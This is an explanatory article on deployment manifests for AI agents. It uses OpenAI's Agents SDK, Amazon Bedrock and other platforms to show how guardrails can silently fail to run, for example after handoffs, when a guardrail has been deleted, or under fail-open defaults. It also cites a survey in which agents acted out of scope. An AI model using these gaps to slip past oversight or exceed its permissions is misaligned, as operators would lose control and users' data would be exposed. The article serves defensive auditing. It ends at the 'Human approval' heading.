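# Deployment manifests that record which guardrails protect which AI agents

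## Agents, guardrails and the record that links them

A deployment manifest for an AI agent is a versioned, machine-readable record of one deployed agent and the guardrails attached to it. It lists the checks on what the agent receives, produces and does, along with their settings, who approved them and the evidence supporting them. Companies need this record once they run more than a handful of agents, because the settings that protect an agent tend to be spread across several places.

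### Agents

An AI agent is a language model set up with instructions and tools so that it can take actions over several steps. It can return text, as a chatbot does, but it can also search a database, file a record, send a payment or transfer the conversation to another agent (a handoff).

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial for companies, compares agents to employees with specific job descriptions and builds a set of them for a private equity firm, a business that buys and later sells other companies. A front-desk agent reads each query and passes it to one of three specialists, which handle possible purchases, companies the firm already owns, and the firm's investors. The model behind these agents only produces a request that names a tool and its parameters, and the firm's own software carries the request out. Much of the protection of agents depends on that software's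 ability to inspect a request before acting on it.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) requires, among other things, that an agent keep state between turns, plan a sequence of actions, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses practical thresholds, such as write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls without help, instead of choosing a definition. An organisation deciding which of its systems need a manifest would probably do better with a lower threshold, since any system below it gets no record.

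### Guardrails

A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's training, that can allow, block, change or escalate an agent's input, output or action. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model keeps that training in every deployment. A guardrail belongs to a particular deployment, so one deployment of a model can lack a guardrail that another has.

An input filter examines a message before the model processes it. The private equity firm's policy includes one that looks for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and another that rejects questions unrelated to private equity. An output filter examines the reply, and the firm's filter blocks any reply containing a phone number or a credit card number. A tool-call check inspects a proposed action, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Human approval holds an action until a person agrees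 to it. A permission limit restricts what the agent can do, regardless of what it requests. For example, the firm gives its agent a read-only database login.

A guardrail's settings matter as much as its name. OpenAI's jailbreak filter is a smaller language model with a confidence threshold of 0.7. If somebody raises the threshold to 0.95, the policy still contains a guardrail called "Jailbreak", but the filter catches fewer jailbreak attempts.

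Input and output filters address most of the risks of a plain chatbot. Chu argues that they cannot do so for an agent, because actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send email can leak the file by doing one after the other. Agent platforms have therefore added points where controls can intervene. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. Microsoft uses "guardrail" for a named collection of controls, while OpenAI uses it for a single check, so guardrail counts from the two platforms are not directly comparable.

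### Why organisations lose track

To find out which guardrails protect the investor specialist in OpenAI's tutorial, a manager at the private equity firm would have to check both the agent's own code, where a developer can attach guardrails to that agent alone, and any central policy file, which applies to every model call made through a guarded client. The tutorial's code gives the front-desk agent a topic check but gives the three specialists no guardrails of their own, so a query to the investor specialist gets the topic check only if it comes through the front-desk agent.

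On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail can be attached to an agent or to its underlying model. An agent with its own guardrail uses only that one, and an agent without one inherits the model's. Administrators can also require minimum controls for model deployments across a subscription. In its set-up instructions, Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent instead of applying a single default. This is sensible advice, but it creates more combinations to remember. An engineer can remember them for five agents, but nobody can for fifty after some staff turnover.

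The number of agents per company is growing well past fifty. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company worldwide will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, and reported that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for them. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, described a customer of the security company CrowdStrike that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 active on its machines. The 18,000 included coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the figure may count many copies of a few products. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the rest were unsanctioned.

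Organisations track their agents no better than they track the agents' settings. An agent registry is an organisation's list of all its agents, with each one's owner, purpose and status. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of surveyed organisations keep a registry in real time, 32% rely on records that lag behind, and 8% have none. Those that do track agents use a mix of standalone databases, identity providers and internal service catalogues. The vendor Strata commissioned the survey, and CrowdStrike sells the tool that found the 18,000, so both companies have a commercial interest in the findings. Still, a company needs a list of its agents before it can record which guardrails each one has.

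### Where the manifest comes from

The term "manifest" and part of the idea come from software operations. An operator can set up a server by typing commands, but this leaves no clear record of the result. With a declarative configuration file, the operator describes the state the system should be in, and a program changes the running system to match. The file is kept in version control, so every change has an author and a date, and a colleague can review it before it takes effect.

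*AgentBound* (2025) applies this to the servers that provide agents with tools. A manifest lists the network addresses and other resources that a tool server may reach, and a container, a sealed-off environment for running a program, blocks all other traffic. The manifests cover access but omit most of what an auditor would ask about, such as who approved the arrangement. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) comes closer to keeping a record for each agent. Its designers found that separate guardrails for every agent soon became hard to manage, so they keep each agent's permitted topics as a versioned record in a central registry and use one list of known attack patterns for all agents.

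The other half of the idea comes from the bill of materials, a structured inventory of the components of a software or AI system. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations, likens it to a list of ingredients. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such lists can look up which of its products contain that component. The 2026 text replaces one from 2021, and its additions include the author's digital signature and a digest of each component. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

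Governments then extended the inventory to AI. In 2023, CISA argued that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. Its seven groups of fields cover areas including models, datasets and infrastructure, but barely cover guardrails. The list includes "input/output filters" as one example of a security control a producer might mention, but has no field for which agent a filter protects or the threshold at which it acts. The working group also considered a separate field for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because different jurisdictions may handle the matter through safety rules.

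These are large omissions for an agent. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, point out that a software inventory may show that an agent includes a browser library without showing whether the agent can email an outsider without approval. A deployment manifest combines the two traditions. Like an inventory, it lists everything with a version and a digest, and like a configuration file, it describes how one particular system should run.

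### Declared, enforced, proved

A manifest is a declaration of which guardrails an organisation intends to run for an agent. Enforcement means that those guardrails do run and can stop an action, and proof means that someone can show afterwards that they ran. A complete, signed manifest can still be wrong, because the guardrails it lists may not be enforced. Guardrails can also be enforced without leaving proof that they ran.

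Microsoft's documentation for Foundry shows that a guardrail control can be configured without being enforced. Foundry offers a groundedness control, which tests whether an answer is supported by the source material supplied. An administrator can add this control to a guardrail and assign the guardrail to an agent, but the control has no effect on the agent because Foundry does not yet support it for agents. It still works for models that use the same guardrail. A manifest copied from the settings would therefore list a check that Foundry does not run for the agent.

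In one test in OpenAI's tutorial, the guarded system blocks a question about sensitive information, but the program's output is poor evidence of which guardrail blocked it. The program prints that it detected and blocked a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a model's input), and it prints that same line whichever guardrail fires. The policy in force included a jailbreak filter and an off-topic filter, either of which might have blocked the question, but not the library's separate guardrail for prompt injection.

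According to the G7 group, a signature on a bill of materials gives assurance about who signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. A signature on a manifest would likewise prove who declared the guardrails, but not whether any of them ran.

Software can check some properties of a declaration before an agent starts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that flags a violation at deployment if an agent's record lacks a purpose, a risk class or an owner. A rule that a human must approve any external message from a high-risk agent can be checked only while the agent runs, because the check depends on which steps the agent has already taken.

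*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rules that accompany an agent, and it arranges the work in much the same order, as a cycle of declaring, doing and auditing. It is less careful about where enforcement happens, since it allows a gateway outside the agent to apply the rules but also has agents read and enforce their own. A rule that a model has only read is closer to an instruction than to a guardrail, because the model may fail to follow it. Columbus quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who takes the stricter view that enforcement belongs "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning".

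Surveys suggest that declaring guardrails is easier than enforcing them. In a further Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by The Paypers, 66% of respondents had established guardrails defining what agents may do. When an agent oversteps its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. These differences matter because overstepping is common. A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). In the Strata-commissioned survey, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment.

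### Model cards, data cards and system cards

AI developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model; data cards, which describe a dataset; and system cards, which cover the risks and safeguards of a whole system. Mavračić classes all three as mainly descriptive because they report how developers built and tested something and do not bind anyone who deploys it. A model card also cannot show what a particular agent is permitted to do, since two companies can build agents on the same model and give them entirely different permissions.

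| Record | What it covers | What it leaves open about one deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model's intended use, test results and known limits | The guardrails that the deploying organisation adds |
| Data card | A dataset's origin, composition, consent status and known biases | The agent's tools, permissions and guardrails |
| System card | A system's risks, safeguards and performance | How a particular customer configured it |
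| Bill of materials | Components, versions and suppliers | Which actions need approval, and which checks run where |
| Deployment manifest | One deployed agent and its guardrails | Whether the guardrails actually ran |

Public documentation of agents is sparse. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of their 30 products, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries concerning safety. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, as opposed to the model inside it. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the index describes the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. That is reasonable for a public catalogue, but it doesn't show which guardrails a customer's own agent has, so the customer has to record them.

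### No agreed standard

No single standard has been agreed for recording which guardrails protect which AI agents. The main formats that approximate such a record are Policy Cards, AgentSpec, the Agent Control Specification, AgentRiskBOM, the agent bill of materials that Chu released with the survey, and the AI version of CycloneDX. AgentSpec and the Agent Control Specification are used to specify agents or the controls on them. CycloneDX is a bill-of-materials format, and OWASP published the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* for it in March 2026.

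Vendors also have their own formats. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in operation, places Policy Cards in the same category as Anthropic's Agent Skills, the action groups of Amazon's Bedrock platform and OpenAI's function-calling schemas. These formats serve different purposes. A function-calling schema, for example, defines the format of a request to a tool and has no field for the name of the person who approved the tool's use. An organisation that wants a manifest today has to assemble it from several such files and add the missing fields.

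## What it means for a guardrail to be attached to an agent

Attachment is the link in configuration that makes a guardrail execute for a particular agent, tool or run. A record that an agent "has" a guardrail omits most of the details of that link. In OpenAI's private equity tutorial, the firm's policy gives the front-desk agent, PEConcierge, two copies of a check named "Contains PII" (personally identifiable information). One copy checks the question for ten kinds of data. The other checks the answer for only eight, because its list omits US Social Security numbers and medical licence numbers. PEConcierge would therefore reject a question containing a Social Security number but could send out an answer containing one. A manifest entry that reads "PEConcierge: Contains PII" would not show this difference.

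### Places of attachment

A developer can attach a guardrail to an agent, to a tool, to a single run, to the client (the code that sends requests to the model), or to a whole platform or project. Where the guardrail is attached determines which traffic it covers.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, each agent's definition includes its guardrails. According to *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the library's page on guardrails, this is because different agents often need different guardrails. For example, the tutorial's topic check, which rejects questions unrelated to private equity, would make no sense for the same company's IT helpdesk.

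A tool guardrail wraps the function that runs when a model requests a tool. OpenAI's example searches the arguments of each call for "sk-", the characters that begin OpenAI's secret keys, and rejects any call that contains them. The guardrail runs no matter which agent makes the call. Human approval is also attached to the tool. When an agent requests a tool that a developer has marked as needing approval, the software pauses the run, returns a saved state and waits for a decision. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the pause still happens after a handoff, or when the request comes from an agent nested inside another. The decision need not come from a person. OpenAI's sample program approves every pending request in a loop, so "requires approval" means little in a manifest unless the entry also identifies the approver.

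A run starts when a program gives an agent some input, and it normally ends when an agent produces a final answer. OpenAI's *Run Config* documents the settings for a whole run, which include input guardrails for the initial input and output guardrails for the final answer, whichever agent writes it. The program that starts the run supplies these settings, so two programs can use the same agent with different guardrails, and the agent's definition won't show the difference. The run settings can also replace the model of every agent in the run, so a manifest compiled only from agent definitions could get the model wrong as well as the guardrails.

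OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes attaching guardrails to the client. A developer replaces the ordinary OpenAI client with a guarded one, which by default fails open, meaning that the call proceeds if a guardrail breaks. The tutorial gives the scope of this method as "All OpenAI calls", but a guarded client can check only the calls that a program sends through it. The tutorial tests its guarded client by sending questions directly to the model, then builds its agents without passing that client to them. Installing the policy package on every team in a company therefore doesn't by itself establish that any team's agents use it.

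Platform guardrails are supposed to remove this dependence on each developer. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes workflow-wide controls that intercept prompts, tool calls and model outputs without changes to agent or tool code. The cloud company DigitalOcean lets an administrator attach one guardrail to many agents from a control panel. But a platform's guardrails may not cover every agent. DigitalOcean does not offer its guardrails for agents that customers build with its Agent Development Kit, so a company may have some agents in its DigitalOcean account that can use them and others that cannot. OpenAI likewise warns that applications built with the Agents SDK do not automatically inherit Auto-review, a safeguard in its coding agent Codex, so developers have to add their own review.

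A guardrail attached at a given place can run at different times. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published code for its Strands Agents SDK that runs checks at three moments: when a user's message arrives, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns a result. A company could use the same guardrail at only one of these moments, and its name and version number would stay the same. The Agent Control Specification distinguishes eight interception points.

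### The rules in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK has unusually explicit rules about where guardrails run, and those rules depend on how the library executes agents. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a run as a loop. The software calls the current agent's model and checks the response. If the response is a final answer, the run ends. If it contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If it contains a handoff, the software keeps the conversation so far, switches to the new agent and calls that agent's model. By default, the loop stops with an error after ten turns.

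According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the agent that starts this loop, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. A tool guardrail wraps a function tool and runs each time an agent calls that tool.

A developer could easily miss that, under these rules, a specialist agent's input guardrails never run if it receives all its work through handoffs. If an agent receives a conversation from one agent and transfers it to another, neither its input nor its output guardrails run. OpenAI explains that input guardrails are for what the user typed, and the user typed it to the first agent. This is reasonable for a jailbreak filter, but less so for a rule about what one specialist may discuss, because the first agent may have no such rule.

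Input guardrails also do not inspect text that arrives later in the run. If a tool returns a web page containing a hidden instruction, the page enters the conversation after the input guardrails have finished. A tool guardrail can inspect the result if that type of tool supports one.

#### When an input guardrail runs

By default, the SDK starts an input guardrail and the agent together to save time, so the agent may already have used tools before the guardrail rejects a message. The tutorial's topic check uses this default, and PEConcierge has a tool that creates deal memos in the firm's records. The agent could create a memo before the check rejects the message, and stopping the run would not delete it. A developer can instead choose blocking mode, which gives very different protection under the same guardrail name because the guardrail finishes before the agent starts.

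OpenAI gives conflicting descriptions of when input guardrails run. The firm's policy puts its jailbreak and topic filters in a stage called "input". The tutorial describes that stage as running before the model call, but the library documentation describes it as running in parallel with it, and reserves a separate "preflight" stage for checks that run beforehand. The library documentation is probably more accurate, in which case someone compiling a manifest from the tutorial would record the wrong timing.

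OpenAI explains that an application can save a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later, but input guardrails do not run again when it resumes. Suppose a firm tightens its jailbreak filter on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a manager approves an action that has been pending since Monday. The run continues even though only Monday's version of the filter has checked its input.

#### What tool guardrails leave out

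OpenAI advises developers to use tool guardrails when they need a check on every tool call in a system of several agents. This works only for function tools, the ones that a developer writes and registers through the SDK. OpenAI lists several exceptions:

- Handoffs. The model sees a handoff as something like a tool, but the SDK processes it separately, and tool guardrails do not run on it.
- Hosted tools, which OpenAI supplies ready-made. *Guardrails*, an unofficial copy of the Python documentation, names them as web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation and hosted MCP tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools).
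- Built-in execution tools, which operate a computer, run shell commands or apply changes to files.
- Agents that a developer has turned into tools for other agents. The function that does this has no direct option for tool guardrails.

These exceptions cover most of what could go wrong with a coding agent, which acts mainly through shell commands and file changes. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands, edits and sensitive MCP actions, so a company can require a person to approve these actions even though it cannot wrap them in a tool guardrail. A manifest that lists "tool guardrails: yes" for such an agent would be badly misleading unless it also named the tools they cover.

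### A question for the investor specialist

In the finished version of the private equity system, PEConcierge is a GuardrailAgent, a type of agent from OpenAI's guardrails library that takes a policy file and automatically sets up the guardrails defined in it. The three specialists, including InvestorRelationsAgent, still have no guardrails. The firm's policy includes a check for personal data in answers, so a reader of the code might assume that this check covers every answer the system gives.

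That depends on where GuardrailAgent attaches the check. According to OpenAI's documentation, the library's prompt injection detector runs before and after each tool call, while all other guardrails, including the one for personal data, attach to the agent's own input and output. OpenAI similarly describes the policy in the JavaScript version as connected to "the agent's input and output guardrails". GuardrailAgent is a convenient way to fill in PEConcierge's own settings, and the SDK's rules about first and last agents still apply to those settings.

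Suppose the firm has given PEConcierge a tool for looking up investors. A manager asks when the next capital call for Fund III is due (a capital call is a demand for money that investors have already committed) and whom to contact at the largest investor. The run starts at PEConcierge, so its four input checks (personal data, harmful content, jailbreaks and topic) run, and the question passes them all. PEConcierge looks up the investor, and the tool returns a contact's phone number. No guardrail inspects this result, because the only check that GuardrailAgent places on tools is the prompt injection detector, which the firm's policy does not include. PEConcierge then hands the conversation, including the phone number, to InvestorRelationsAgent, which repeats the number in its answer.

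No guardrail checks that answer. InvestorRelationsAgent is the last agent in the chain, so only its output guardrails would run, and it has none. PEConcierge has an output guardrail that blocks phone numbers, but it does not run because PEConcierge did not write the final answer. InvestorRelationsAgent's instructions tell it never to share confidential information about investors, but instructions are not a guardrail.

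This result follows from OpenAI's documented rules, but the tutorial's tests would not have exposed it. The tutorial sends four questions to the finished system, and input checks block three. The fourth, about the return on Fund II, gets a harmless reply, and the program does not print which agent wrote it. The output check also makes no mistakes on 21 sample texts, but the tutorial applies it to them directly, without agents or handoffs. A better test would have InvestorRelationsAgent return a dummy phone number after a handoff and check whether the number reaches the user.

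### The effective guardrail set

The effective guardrail set consists of the guardrails that actually run on a particular path through one or more agents. For a path that starts at agent a₁, ends at agent aₙ and calls tools t₁ to tₘ, the Agents SDK's rules give

E = P ∪ R ∪ I(a₁) ∪ O(aₙ) ∪ T(t₁) ∪ … ∪ T(tₘ)

where ∪ means "combined with". P contains the guardrails that the platform applies, together with those of a guarded client if the agents use one. R contains the run's own guardrails, I(a₁) the input guardrails of the first agent, O(aₙ) the output guardrails of the last agent, and T(t) the guardrails on a tool. The formula is for a run that reaches a final answer. If an input guardrail stops the run, the output guardrails have nothing to inspect.

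In the investor example, P and R are empty, PEConcierge supplies four input checks, InvestorRelationsAgent supplies no output checks, and the tools have no guardrails, so the effective set contains only the four input checks. A manifest with one list per agent would list five guardrails for PEConcierge and none for InvestorRelationsAgent. Neither list, nor the two combined, matches the set that protected the manager's question and its answer.

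The table below applies the formula to several paths. The last three rows show possible repairs.

| Path | Personal data check on the question | Harmful content, jailbreak and topic checks | Personal data check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEConcierge answers by itself | Runs | Run | Runs |
| PEConcierge hands off to any specialist | Runs | Run | Does not run |
| The run starts and ends at InvestorRelationsAgent | Does not run | Do not run | Does not run |
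| Handoff to InvestorRelationsAgent, with the full policy on both agents | Runs, from PEConcierge | Run, from PEConcierge | Runs, from InvestorRelationsAgent |
| Handoff to InvestorRelationsAgent, with the answer check also attached to the run | Runs | Run | Runs |
| PEConcierge uses InvestorRelationsAgent as a tool and writes the answer itself | Runs | Run | Runs |

The case in the third row can arise in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI treats each call to the run function as one turn, and the application chooses which agent starts each turn. If the application starts the manager's follow-up turn with InvestorRelationsAgent, so that the manager can continue with the same specialist, the follow-up question gets no checks, although the opening question would have had four.

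A list of guardrails per agent is accurate when one agent handles a run alone, because that agent is both first and last, so all its input and output guardrails execute. A developer who tests each agent separately will therefore see every listed guardrail working and can easily overlook the problem.

Recording every path would be impossible in a system where agents can hand work back and forth. But the agent-level part of the formula depends only on the first and last agents, so a system of N agents needs at most N² combinations. The firm's four agents would have 16, but only seven can occur because PEConcierge is the only agent that can hand off work. A run that starts at PEConcierge can end at any of the four agents, and a run that starts at one of the three specialists ends there. Fifty agents could have 2,500 combinations, which a program can calculate from the agents' definitions but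 which are too many to maintain by hand. Tool guardrails need a separate record for each tool, since they run wherever the tool does.

#### Choosing a repair

Each repair in the table has a drawback. Giving InvestorRelationsAgent the full policy adds five guardrails to its definition, but only the output check runs after a handoff. The other four are useful if an application can start a run with that agent. Attaching the answer check to the run covers all the specialists, but every program that starts a run has to include it. If a nightly report script called InvestorRelationsAgent without including the check, the agent's answer would not be checked.

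Turning the specialist into a tool keeps PEConcierge in charge of the final answer. It also adds a model call, because PEConcierge has to write the answer after the specialist replies, and the developer cannot attach tool guardrails directly to a specialist used as a tool. The run-level check is probably the best choice for the private equity firm, provided that the firm has a single entry point to its agents and can keep other programs from bypassing it.

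The Agents SDK has two other hooks that can do a guardrail's job, though OpenAI does not call them guardrails. A handoff filter edits what the next agent receives, and could remove the phone number before InvestorRelationsAgent sees it. A model input filter edits the conversation just before each model call, for every agent in the run. Developers can set a handoff filter for the whole run, but a filter on an individual handoff overrides it. A firm could require a run-level filter that removes personal data, and a developer could override it on one handoff by adding a filter that shortens long conversations. A manifest that covers only what the SDK calls guardrails would omit both filters.

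None of these repairs improves the check itself. The firm's list of personal data includes phone numbers, email addresses and bank details but not people's names, so an answer that named an investor and the amount committed would still pass.

### Versions and aliases on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for building applications on AI models, attaches a guardrail to a version of an agent. Each agent has an editable draft and can have numbered versions, whose settings are read-only. Applications reach the agent through an alias, a named pointer to a particular version. AWS recommends that production aliases point to a numbered version, since anyone with edit permission can change the draft at any time.

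In July 2026, the security company Trend Micro published *Ensure Guardrails Are Associated with All Active Bedrock Agents*, a procedure for checking these agents, which AWS's console now labels "Agents Classic". The auditor starts from the alias, looks up which agent version it points to, reads the guardrail's identifier and version stored there, and then checks in Bedrock whether the guardrail still exists and is ready. An auditor who starts from the draft instead may check a guardrail that customers never encounter.

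Bedrock guardrails have their own versions, including a draft. In Trend Micro's example, version 1 of the agent refers to the draft of its guardrail. The draft can be edited, so the agent's protection can change while its version number stays the same. A manifest for a Bedrock agent needs to record the alias, the agent version, the guardrail identifier and the guardrail version, and it should flag a draft of either the agent or the guardrail.

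Checking that a guardrail still exists matters because an administrator can delete it without changing the agents that use it, and those agents keep the old identifier. According to Trend Micro, which sells software that performs this check, an agent in this state "silently loses all content filtering", along with its protection against prompt injection and its removal of personal data, but still looks protected to anyone who reads only its configuration. An operator who depends on Bedrock should confirm this on a test agent, because a platform could instead refuse the request when the guardrail is missing.

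Trend Micro's instructions for repairing such an agent appear to omit a necessary step, which is to publish a new version of the agent and move the production alias to it. The instructions cover attaching a new guardrail by updating the agent and confirming that the guardrail is ready. But an update changes the draft, and the production alias may still point to version 1, which contains the identifier of the deleted guardrail. Trend Micro does warn that the update command replaces the agent's whole configuration and clears or resets any optional settings the operator leaves out. An engineer who meant only to change an agent's description could therefore remove its guardrail.

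When an administrator destroys a guardrail on DigitalOcean, the platform detaches it from every agent that used it, so the agents' settings no longer list it. The agents are as unprotected as they would be on Bedrock, but an auditor can see this from the settings alone, whereas on Bedrock the auditor also has to look up the guardrail.

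## What a manifest should contain, field by field

An on-call engineer may need a manifest to find out who owns an agent, while an auditor may need it to find out who agreed to let the agent send email unchecked. No published format has a field for every such question, but two come fairly close. AgentSpec, an open-source format, uses a single file, `agent.yaml`, to describe an agent's model, tools, guardrails and other parts. Mavračić's Policy Cards format concentrates on the rules an agent must follow. A company could take most of its fields from these two and the rest from vendors' formats.

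### Identifying the agent

The identifier should be permanent. In AML, another format for describing agents, an agent's identifier cannot change once a version is published, and a fundamentally different agent needs a new one, according to Alirion's *Agent Definition Specification*. AML's version numbers also reflect the size of a change. New wording in the instructions changes the last digit, while a breaking change to the agent's tools or data formats changes the first, so a reviewer can spot a breaking change from the number alone.

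A manifest should record the environment (development, testing or production), but `agent.yaml` has no field for it. An example in AgentSpec's *Compliance & Audit* shows how this omission can cause trouble. AgentSpec audits an agent against a list of rules, and a company can suppress a rule it considers inapplicable. The example suppresses a rule about storing API keys because the agent runs only in development. If somebody deploys the same file to production, the rule stays suppressed.

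The owner is the team currently responsible for the agent, which may not include the person who wrote it. Policy Cards require an owner, AML recommends one, and AgentSpec has only an optional author. A statement of purpose helps a reviewer notice a tool that doesn't belong, such as a payment tool on an agent that answers questions. The risk tier determines which guardrails the company's rules require. AgentSpec's required description can hold the purpose, but the format has no risk tier. *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, has a similar requirement that every agent's file classify the sensitivity of the data involved. This covers only part of the risk, because an agent that handles only public data can still send a damaging email.

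The model field should contain the provider's exact, dated model name. AML agent files use a short name such as `claude-4-sonnet`, which a separate file maps to `us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0`. The short name is convenient, but the platform team can map it to a different model without changing the agent's file. The manifest should also list any fallback model. GymCoach, the example fitness assistant in AgentSpec's *Manifest Schema Reference*, runs on a Llama model and switches to GPT-4 if the Llama service times out, so a manifest with a single model field would give the wrong model for some of its conversations.

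A manifest should also contain a digest of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. GymCoach's prompt is in a separate file, with a `hotReload` setting that apparently lets developers change the prompt while the agent is running. After such a change, GymCoach would still be version 1.0.0, but the digest would change.

The list of tools should give the limits that apply to this agent. AML keeps general limits in a shared registry, and an agent's own file can tighten but not loosen them. In Alirion's example, the registry lets agents send up to three emails per run without approval, while a customer support agent can send only one and needs approval for it. A manifest that copied the registry's limits would overstate what the support agent can do.

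### Identifying each guardrail and its settings

A guardrail entry in `agent.yaml` begins with a type, such as `toxicity-filter`, and has no identifier or version. That is enough to set up a filter, but not to establish later which version was in use. AML gives every guardrail a permanent identifier, a version and a status, but agents' files refer to it by identifier alone, as Alirion's *Guardrail Definition Specification* explains. This makes maintenance easy, because a correction to one guardrail reaches every agent that uses it, but it also means that an agent's file doesn't show which version applied on a given day. The manifest therefore has to add the version and, preferably, a digest.

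Version numbers can mislead without a digest. The policy file in OpenAI's private equity tutorial begins with `version: 1`, which is probably the file format's version, and the package that contains the file is version 0.1.0. The package's install command doesn't specify a version, so teams get whatever is current. Two teams that install it a week apart could have different jailbreak thresholds while both believe they are using version 1.

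The field that records where a guardrail is attached also needs to record when it runs. AML has four positions: the agent's input, the arguments of a tool call, the tool's result and the agent's output. AgentSpec's guardrail section has only input and output, so it can't list a check on a tool call. AgentSpec also describes its guardrails as running before and after every model call, but OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a run. A company that used `agent.yaml` to generate an Agents SDK application would have to check which behavior the application has.

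A manifest should record each threshold as a number, with its scale and whether a higher value makes the guardrail stricter or laxer. Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, accepts a severity threshold between 0.01 and 1.0, or the words Low, Medium and High, according to its guide *Safety and guardrails*. AML uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. AgentSpec's filter for prompt injection has a sensitivity of low, medium or high. A high sensitivity presumably catches more attempts, while a high severity threshold catches fewer, so "high" in a manifest could describe either a strict guardrail or a lax one.

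If a model runs the check, the manifest should also name that model, since a different one may score the same message differently. The jailbreak filter in OpenAI's tutorial specifies GPT-4.1 mini. An earlier topic check in the tutorial specifies no model, so it runs on the library's default, which a library update could change even if the firm's code stays the same.

The action on a hit can also differ between guardrails of the same name. OpenAI's check for personal data blocks an answer only if its `block` setting is on; otherwise it masks the data and lets the answer through. Even a guardrail that blocks by default may not stop anything, because the application can suppress the block and handle the violation itself, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. Kore.ai offers seven actions and recommends starting with a warning and switching to blocking later. This is a good way to find false alarms,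 but a new guardrail may stop nothing in its first weeks, and the manifest should show that.

### When a guardrail breaks

The manifest needs a field for what happens when a guardrail itself fails, for example because a scanning service times out or a developer misconfigures a check. The field should record whether the guardrail fails open, which lets the action go ahead, or fails closed, which stops it. Readers can't infer this from the guardrail's name, threshold or action on a hit.

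Kore.ai's platform fails open by default, meaning that it lets a message through when a guardrail produces an error. A configuration mistake can therefore disable a guardrail permanently. Some Kore.ai rules read the message content, the session's stored data or the results of tools, and these rules work only if a developer has turned on a separate execution setting. Without that setting, the rule produces an error each time it runs. A manifest could list such a rule with a strict threshold and the action "block", even though the rule had never blocked a message.

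OpenAI's guardrails library also fails open by default. OpenAI confusingly calls this "fail-safe" mode and the alternative "fail-secure", and gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure. If a developer misspells `gpt-4.1-mini` in the jailbreak filter's settings, the filter returns "not triggered" for every message, the same result it gives for a harmless one.

The label "fail closed" can cover several behaviours. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin for the scanning service Prisma AIRS that fails closed by default. When a scan fails, the plugin blocks an incoming message at one point and replaces an outgoing message with an error at another. Just before the agent starts, it stores a "block" result and adds a warning.

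Alirion avoids the two labels. When an AML guardrail times out, the agent receives an artificial severity score and compares it with its threshold, as it would a real score. Alirion describes the maximum score, 10, as equivalent to failing closed, but this is true only if the agent blocks on a hit. In one of Alirion's examples, a content moderation guardrail on an agent's output has the action "warn", so a timeout would produce a warning and then release the answer. The manifest should record what happens after a timeout, because otherwise readers have to work it out from two files, the guardrail's and the agent's.

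Cisco's DefenseClaw, a tool for guarding coding agents, has three separate fail-mode settings. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains that one applies when the DefenseClaw gateway returns a faulty response, another applies when the gateway is unreachable, and the third lets a developer override the first in a single terminal session. Operators can still edit an older field, `fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed", but the scripts that guard the agent ignore it and fail open by default. With these defaults, a manifest generated from the older field would record that the scripts fail closed when they actually fail open.

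A manifest should record the behaviour that takes effect when a guardrail fails, in plain words such as "allow" and "block", with separate values for different kinds of failure if the platform distinguishes them. The better choice depends on the deployment. Cisco recommends failing open (allowing) on developers' laptops, build machines and some production systems, noting that blocking during an outage would stop developers' work whenever the gateway restarted. For an agent that discusses investors' money, a delayed answer is probably better than an unchecked one.

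### Human approval

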